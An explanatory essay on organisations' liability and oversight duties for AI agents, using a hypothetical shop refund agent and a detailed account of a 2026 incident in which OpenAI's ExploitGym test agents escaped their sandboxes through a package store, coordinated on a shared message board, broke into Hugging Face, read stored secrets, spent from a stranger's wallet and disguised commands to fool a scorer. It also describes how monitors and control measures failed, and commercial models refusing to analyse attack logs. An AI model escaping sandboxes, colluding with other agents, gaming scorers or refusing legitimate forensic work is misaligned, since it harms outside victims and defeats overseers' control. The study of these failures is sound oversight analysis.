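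Giving reviewers the agent's reasons is not a dependable solution. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations from AI systems do not consistently reduce automation bias in medicine and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. In a simulation it describes with 223 health professionals, correct advice helped greatly, but wrong advice lowered accuracy below what they achieved alone. The monitor of Mythos 5 had much the same weakness, flagging far fewer of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning. Reviewers should see the order and the warehouse records before the agent's argument.

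A second check adds little if it misses the same cases as the first. The testers rejected only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. At their overall rejection rate of 13.6%, they would have rejected about 16. They therefore did worse than usual on the commands the classifier missed, perhaps because some dangerous commands resemble harmless ones. Adding the testers' decisions to the classifier's would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

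AI models can also share blind spots. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* warns that an AI system that evaluates another may make correlated errors or prefer output like its own. Two monitors that each miss 20% of breaches will together miss 4% if their errors are independent, but 20% if they miss the same breaches. The shop can reduce this risk by using a monitor from a different developer than the agent's, along with a simple program, without AI, that adds up the refunds on each order.

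### Rewards, penalties and corrections

Kolt argues that pay and the threat of dismissal, which motivate employees, do not work on AI agents because they have no inherent interest in money or reputation. A developer could make an agent care about its own resources, but that would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. The problem is often a lack of competence rather than loyalty, as it usually is when an agent misstates the refund policy, and a bonus would not fix that. Enforcement through fines or disgrace is also limited, because these deter only those who care about them. On monitoring, Kolt quotes the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price on the "basic tautological challenge" of having people check systems designed to outperform them.

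The threat of a penalty can influence some AI models even though they have nothing to lose. In the toner-buying tests by Okamoto, Erol and Erol, one model complied far less often when the prompt described an audit as unlikely and the fine as small. Another model did not react at all, so the shop cannot rely on threats as it might with a cashier. Penalties in training affect behaviour more directly, but they can have unintended effects. When OpenAI penalised certain intentions, its models learned to hide them.

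Random checks may not deter an AI agent the way they deter a person. A cashier who knows that the manager examines one transaction in a hundred has a reason to be careful with all of them. If an agent does not respond this way, checks are useful only for finding breaches or estimating how many there are.

When a check finds a breach, correcting an AI agent can have a much wider effect than reprimanding an employee. If the shop warns one of its 20 cashiers, the other 19 may carry on as before. If it lowers the refund agent's payment limit, the change can take effect in every copy within minutes, and a developer that retrains the model can correct it for all its customers. But unlike cashiers, who make different mistakes, copies of an agent are likely to share the same one, and a badly worded correction will affect them all. The shop should therefore try a new instruction on one copy first,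 unless the breach is serious enough to justify pausing them all.

Dismissing an AI agent also differs from dismissing an employee. Kolt notes that switching off an agent may be costly, or impossible if the agent can resist. The shop can make the refund agent harmless by withdrawing its access to payments, which doesn't require the agent's cooperation. How much this costs depends on whether the shop still employs anyone who can handle refunds.

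Kolt's doubts about monitoring are most persuasive where nobody can easily tell a good decision from a bad one, such as when an agent sets a shop's prices. They are less persuasive for a payment limit, which software can check exactly. Kolt also accepts that agents are in some respects easier to observe than people, because they can record their own activity in detail and researchers can experiment on them in ways that would be impossible with people. For example, the shop can give its agent the same tempting request a thousand times with payments disabled.

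### Who answers for a missed breach

An automated monitor cannot be held responsible for its mistakes, and a company may be tempted to put the responsibility on a person who could not have prevented them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites the legal scholar Fink's warning that the human overseer risks becoming a "liability sponge". Suppose one employee has to approve 500 refunds in an eight-hour day, which leaves about 58 seconds for each. When a wrongful refund gets through, the log records both the employee's approval and how little time they had for it. A court would have good reason to treat that workload as the company's own carelessness.

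A human check can give a claimant another basis for suing, because an employee, unlike software, can owe a duty of care. If an employee carelessly approves a refund at a seller's expense, and the court finds that the employee owed the seller that duty, the shop would be vicariously liable however carefully it had trained and supervised the employee. Removing the human check would be a poor response, because the shop could still be negligent for letting the agent pay large refunds unchecked.

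### Privacy limits on monitoring

The law limits how far employers may monitor their staff, even to enforce a legitimate rule. In *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), a company that had forbidden personal use of its computers recorded an engineer's messages for just over a week and then dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights held that Romania had failed to protect his privacy. Its courts had not properly examined whether the company had warned him that it might read his messages, what reasons it had for monitoring him, or whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

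The refund agent has no private life for privacy rules to protect, and the shop can record its every action without warning it and store the records cheaply. This supports a heavier duty to monitor agents than employees, even if agents are just as trustworthy, because monitoring them is cheaper and less intrusive. A careful employer might reasonably decide not to read a cashier's messages, but a deployer that fails to record its agent's payments cannot justify this by citing the agent's privacy or a large expense.

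However, the agent's logs contain other people's data, including personal details that customers mention when they explain a return. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports that the Spanish authority holds the deploying company responsible for such data no matter how autonomously the agent handles it. The authority also wants companies to keep an agent's memory separate for each user and purpose, limit how long they store it, and make it possible to erase. An agent that can read an employee's inbox raises another problem, because EU law separately protects the confidentiality of electronic communications, including those of people who wrote to that employee.

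Measures against careless approval also raise concerns about workers' privacy again. An organization that plants test cases, times each decision and looks for signs of fatigue is monitoring its staff, and must explain what data it collects and why it needs that data. It could tell reviewers that some cases are planted without saying which, and use the results to reduce their workload before using them to discipline anyone.

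These objections apply much more strongly to reading conversations than to checking actions. Software can find a split refund from the order number, amounts and times, without knowing why the customer returned the chair. The shop can therefore check every payment automatically and have staff open a conversation only after an alert or a complaint, or for a random audit. Some breaches, such as a false promise to a customer, appear only in the conversation. An automated monitor can scan for those without showing every message to an employee, though the scan itself processes personal data and needs a lawful basis.

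## What is owed once a warning or breach appears

Suppose the shop's monitor flags two refunds of £175 on one order, and an employee confirms that nobody approved them. The shop now knows that its agent splits refunds, and a court would judge the shop partly by how it responds. The shop should stop the agent or narrow its permissions, preserve the records, look for related breaches, tell the people affected, repair the restriction, and test the repair before restoring access.

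### From the alert to the restart

The agent acts every 12 seconds, so the shop has to limit it before anyone fully understands what went wrong. If staff already know the route the agent used, they can narrow its permissions, for example by holding every second refund on an order for approval. Otherwise, they should withdraw the refund tool until they find the route.

An unconfirmed alert calls for a smaller response than a confirmed breach. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) states that, for the company's most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A shop with 254 alerts a week gets one after about every 40 minutes of work. If it paused its agent for half an hour each time, the agent would be idle more than 40% of the time. Holding only the flagged payment barely interrupts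 the agent's work, and the shop can keep the full stop for confirmed breaches and signs of a wider problem.

The shop should preserve the records next, because a repair can destroy them. Before anyone rewrites the instructions, it should copy the conversation, the log entries, the version numbers and the permissions in force. It should also suspend automatic deletion, which might otherwise remove the reasoning traces within weeks.

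One split refund suggests there are others. The shop can list every order that received more than £200 in total refunds without approval, going back at least to the last change of model or instructions. The list should include blocked attempts and store credit.

Suppose the search finds 30 split refunds, 12 of them at independent sellers' expense. The shop should tell those sellers which order was affected, the amount and the repayment date, even if it doesn't yet know the cause. It should also tell the agent's developer, because other shops may have the same fault. If the agent has leaked personal data, UK law normally gives the shop 72 hours to tell the regulator.

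Before the shop chooses a fix, it has to find out why the agent split the refund. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that AI companies log incidents systematically and investigate the causes of the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. A split refund is probably too minor to need outside investigators. Whatever the cause, capping the total refunded on each order is safer than rewording the agent's instructions, because the cap works even if the agent misunderstands them.

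Finally, the shop should give the agent the same temptation many times with payments disabled. An agent that breaks the rule on 1% of such occasions has about a 5% chance of passing 300 trials, by the formula used for random checks. With 50 such occasions a week, it would commit a breach about once a fortnight. After 1,000 trials without a breach, the highest plausible rate is about 0.3%, or one breach every seven weeks. Staff should also test the new cap directly by submitting forbidden payments, because an agent that behaves well never triggers it.

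### Why a warning raises the standard

A warning changes both sides of the Hand formula. A careful organisation would now consider harm more likely, and precautions often become less burdensome because the organisation knows where to put them.

A leak of customers' bank details would cost the shop £1 million. Suppose the shop thinks there is a 20% chance that its agent would cause such a leak once in ten years on average, and an 80% chance that the rate is once in a hundred years. The expected loss is about £540 a week, so the shop need not buy a precaution that costs £800 a week. Then, in the first year, a customer tricks the agent into sending the file, and only a network fault stops it. Nobody has lost anything, but the shop can now foresee another attempt. Such an event is about nine times as likely at the higher rate, so the probability of that rate rises from 20% to about 70%. The expected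 loss is now about £1,400 a week, and a careful shop would buy the precaution.

In an August letter to OpenAI, state attorneys general (2026) argued that the company was "on notice of the risks" before its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They cited several warning signs, including earlier tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected.

A warning raises the duty only for the kind of harm it would lead a careful person to expect. Rudeness to customers, for example, is not notice that an agent will leak their bank details. Hindsight can also make a warning look clearer than it was, because someone who knows the outcome can easily pick the one real signal out of hundreds of false ones. But a company cannot plead ignorance because only one department knew of the warning. In the Blakeley case, the supervisor's knowledge counted as the company's,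 and US courts generally treat what employees learn in their work the same way.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access, and OpenAI did not intend the agents to communicate with one another. The agents could install software through Artifactory, a package store inside OpenAI's network that had internet access.

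Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents also had written instructions, which allowed each agent to use only one specified flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

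| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left each other notes in the package store during training and, by 26 May, reached the internet through it | A team at OpenAI saw some of this late in the month |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the store | On-call staff traced an alert to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known routes and rebuilt it |
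| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again through a different flaw | OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut the agents out |
| 16–17 July | Continued to target OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | Gained administrator access to part of that network | An alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the test |
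| 20–21 July | Could no longer run the test | OpenAI linked the two incidents on 20 July and disclosed its role on 21 July |

By the time OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, two groups of its staff had seen agents using the store as a message board. The leaders who handled the July outage did not realize the board existed or understand why it mattered. They had found a compromised server and repaired it, which would have been a sensible response to an ordinary security fault. OpenAI's accounts differ slightly on how serious the earlier lapse was. Its technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says "should have", which is much closer to an admission of carelessness.

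The May breaches were more than a warning, because OpenAI trained the model that led the attack while agents could still use the board and reach the internet. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around their limits. A developer that misses a breach in training may therefore teach the next version to repeat it, a risk that a deployer running only a finished model does not face.

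At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on 41 servers, obtained production credentials and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a response much like the sequence above. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, called in forensic specialists and told the police. It used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events within hours. The commercial models it tried first refused to read the attack logs because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company used an open model on its own computers instead. An organisation that plans to have AI analyse its records should check beforehand that the model will accept attack logs.

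On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about activity inside its own network. At 14:43, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. If they had followed the 30-minute rule that OpenAI has since adopted, counting from the alert, they would have stopped the tests about two hours before the agents read the secrets.

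OpenAI found the link to Hugging Face through preserved records. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files they had saved from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Without the saved files, the companies might have spent much longer investigating one attack as two separate ones.

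This also settles most of the dispute over who discovered the incident. OpenAI said in its disclosure of 21 July 2026 that its own security team found the anomalous activity. The attorneys general object that OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion. Both are right, but OpenAI's team detected the agents in OpenAI's network six days after the agents had lost access to Hugging Face's network.

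### The search for other victims

OpenAI then began the wider search. IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that the search covers roughly 50 petabytes of data and that Hugging Face remains the most severe case found. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that the company had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September.

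Many breaches had gone unnoticed for months. *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, an article on the Romanian news site Financiarul, counted 19 incidents on OpenAI's reporting page in October, most of them from May or June. In one incident on 26 June, a model found a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet and spent from it to complete its task. OpenAI discovered this only in September.

Outsiders found some of the activity first. Fortune (2026) reports that the Nightingale collective, a group of researchers, traced messages on a German wiki to what appeared to be OpenAI's agents. The wiki's moderators had begun deleting the pages in June. The activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses tied to OpenAI, and the researchers inferred that employees had learned of it and intervened. OpenAI had not disclosed the episode. According to SiliconANGLE, the company explained that it regarded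 the wiki messages as another case of the misaligned behaviour already described in its research, but the Hugging Face breach as a security incident.

That distinction did not help the moderators, who were cleaning up after somebody else's software and did not know whose it was. It may make sense inside a laboratory, but telling the people affected about a breach should not depend on whether it counts as a research finding or a security incident.

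### Which safeguards the tests lacked

OpenAI's products have several protections that the ExploitGym agents lacked, including classifiers that normally detect and block dangerous hacking requests. OpenAI turned the classifiers off on purpose. It needs to know what a model can do in order to choose safeguards for release, and it can't learn that if the model refuses the task. Later tests found that the classifiers would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym work as unsafe.

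The agents also had only a light, general system prompt. When OpenAI repeated the test with the prompt and surrounding software of its coding product, the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. Another safeguard, auto-review, has a second model check tool calls that need special permissions. OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run the company examined.

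OpenAI already had monitors that read reasoning traces, and used them on most of its internal coding agents and many training runs, but not on these tests. In the replay described earlier, OpenAI's current monitors raised an alert more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. ANI's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* puts that alert about 30 minutes after the agents' first escape.

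OpenAI produced all these results itself, after studying the attack. The claim about monitoring applies to the system it runs now, not the one it had in July. An alert also doesn't prevent anything by itself. On 27 June, one reached the on-call staff, who identified the test responsible and let it run.

The research reason explains the absence of some safeguards better than others. Blocking classifiers would have spoiled the measurement, and a stricter prompt might have too. A monitor that only reads the agents' work and alerts a person changes a test's result only if someone decides to stop the test, so its absence looks more like a gap in coverage than a requirement of the experiment. OpenAI's account is consistent with this, since the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not included these tests.

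OpenAI now requires monitoring of reasoning traces in all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For models of the stronger Astra class, it requires monitoring whenever they use tools. OpenAI is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers an alert, and specifying who can stop a run and who can approve its restart. Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored.

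OpenAI has since had reason to use these rules. After the September escape described earlier, it paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, according to ANI. In July, it had restarted the tests within about two days of opening a security incident.

### What the independent investigation adds

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts. Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began soon joined in. Their reasoning traces show they recognised the attack as outside their task. Some refused, but most took part because they thought doing so would help their fellow agents.

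The investigation also changes the explanation for the agents' attack. OpenAI's July disclosure described agents looking for the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already work out the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. The agents believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by cheating, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. A repair that only hid the answers more securely would not have removed the motive.

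In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents had disguised commands as other commands. The cases the investigators found were small trials, and the agents meant to fool the automated scorer rather than people. An organisation should still preserve network and payment records as well as the agent's transcript, because an agent that can alter its tools may be able to alter what appears in the transcript.

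Most of the agents stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why, but suspect that some outside process ended the runs.

Their report cannot confirm OpenAI's account of the warnings or the missing safeguards. OpenAI and the investigators agreed to exclude the signs in May, the later break-in at OpenAI, the effectiveness of safeguards and the planned repairs from the review. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though the investigators state that it made no undisclosed redactions important to their conclusions. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and about 5% of the attacking agents ran on the same model. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter questioning whether OpenAI had limited the review and whether the activity was broader than it had acknowledged.

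### The employer's defence as an exercise

Several authorities are examining OpenAI's conduct. Alabama is investigating what its attorney general calls a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards", according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports a subpoena from Delaware. The four-part workplace defence described earlier plays no part in these cases, and applying it here has no legal force.

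OpenAI did restrict the agents by cutting their sandboxes off from the internet and telling them which flaw to use. The barrier's weakness was a shared package store with its own internet connection, which agents had already abused in May.

The evidence on whether OpenAI communicated the limit adequately is mixed. The agents understood well enough that Hugging Face was out of bounds, and one called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning trace. But a fuller system prompt cut this behaviour more than a hundredfold, so OpenAI had a much more effective way to communicate the limit. OpenAI could answer that using the full prompt would have defeated the purpose of the test. That argument is weaker against adding a single sentence forbidding attacks on real companies, which need not have made the agents any worse at the assigned task.

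OpenAI's delay in discovering its agents' role in the Hugging Face intrusion is harder to defend. Its security tools raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, but it did not connect its agents to the intrusion until 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. It had chosen these agents for their hacking ability and run them without the usual classifiers, yet it had no monitor reading their reasoning.

Enforcement before the attack was mixed. Letting the test continue on 27 June resembled Blakeley's unrecorded reprimands, because staff found a violation and did nothing that would prevent the next one. The response on 5 and 6 July was much better. OpenAI shut down the store, removed the shared credentials, blocked the routes it knew about and reported the flaw to the store's developer, JFrog. The thorough measures came after 19 July, and the Commission gave Blakeley little credit for discipline that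 began after the accident.

OpenAI's best argument is that the agents used flaws nobody knew about, and no company can repair a flaw before someone finds it. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store failed on 6 July, so a simple test of the repair would probably have passed. The successful attempt came about 35 hours later by another route.

The argument is a better defence for the flaw than for the restart. OpenAI had evidence from May that agents would look for a way out through this store, and from June that they could take control of it. A careful organisation could have foreseen another escape without predicting the exact flaw. OpenAI could have kept the tests stopped while its own models attacked the new barrier, or restarted a few agents under close watch instead of launching tens of thousands. On these facts, OpenAI would probably fail on discovery.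 It would probably also fail on enforcement, because of the events of 27 June and the quick restart.

The developer might also reply that this was research, not a product on sale. California's attorney general rejects that distinction. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) quotes him as saying that developers are responsible for preventing cyberattacks "either during model testing and development" or in service. No court has yet adopted his position in this matter, but the principle makes sense because Hugging Face suffered the same intrusion whatever the purpose of the run.

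### How far the lesson reaches

The refund agent could not have done any of this. It cannot run code or browse the internet, it normally uses a model with the developer's safeguards switched on, and the shop does not run thousands of copies for days on unsolvable tasks. A shop that built OpenAI's monitoring system for it would spend money guarding against the wrong danger. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* draws conventional lessons even from the Hugging Face case, such as giving software only the permissions it needs, making its credentials expire quickly and monitoring how it uses them.

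Delay can still be expensive for a small deployer. If a fraudster gets the refund agent to pay out £180 every minute, a delay of five and a half hours, as long as OpenAI took on 19 July, would cost the shop about £60,000. A limit of £5,000 on each day's refunds would stop the payments after 27 minutes without a night shift, and one named employee could decide in the morning whether to lift it. That employee needs to see earlier warnings as well as the latest one.

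Impossible tasks are the other danger that the shop shares with OpenAI. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The refund agent faces a smaller version of this problem when a customer is owed £350 on a Sunday and nobody is there to approve the refund. If it is instructed to resolve every complaint before closing the conversation, it has a reason to look for a way to pay without approval. The shop should let it record the claim, promise an answer on Monday and stop.
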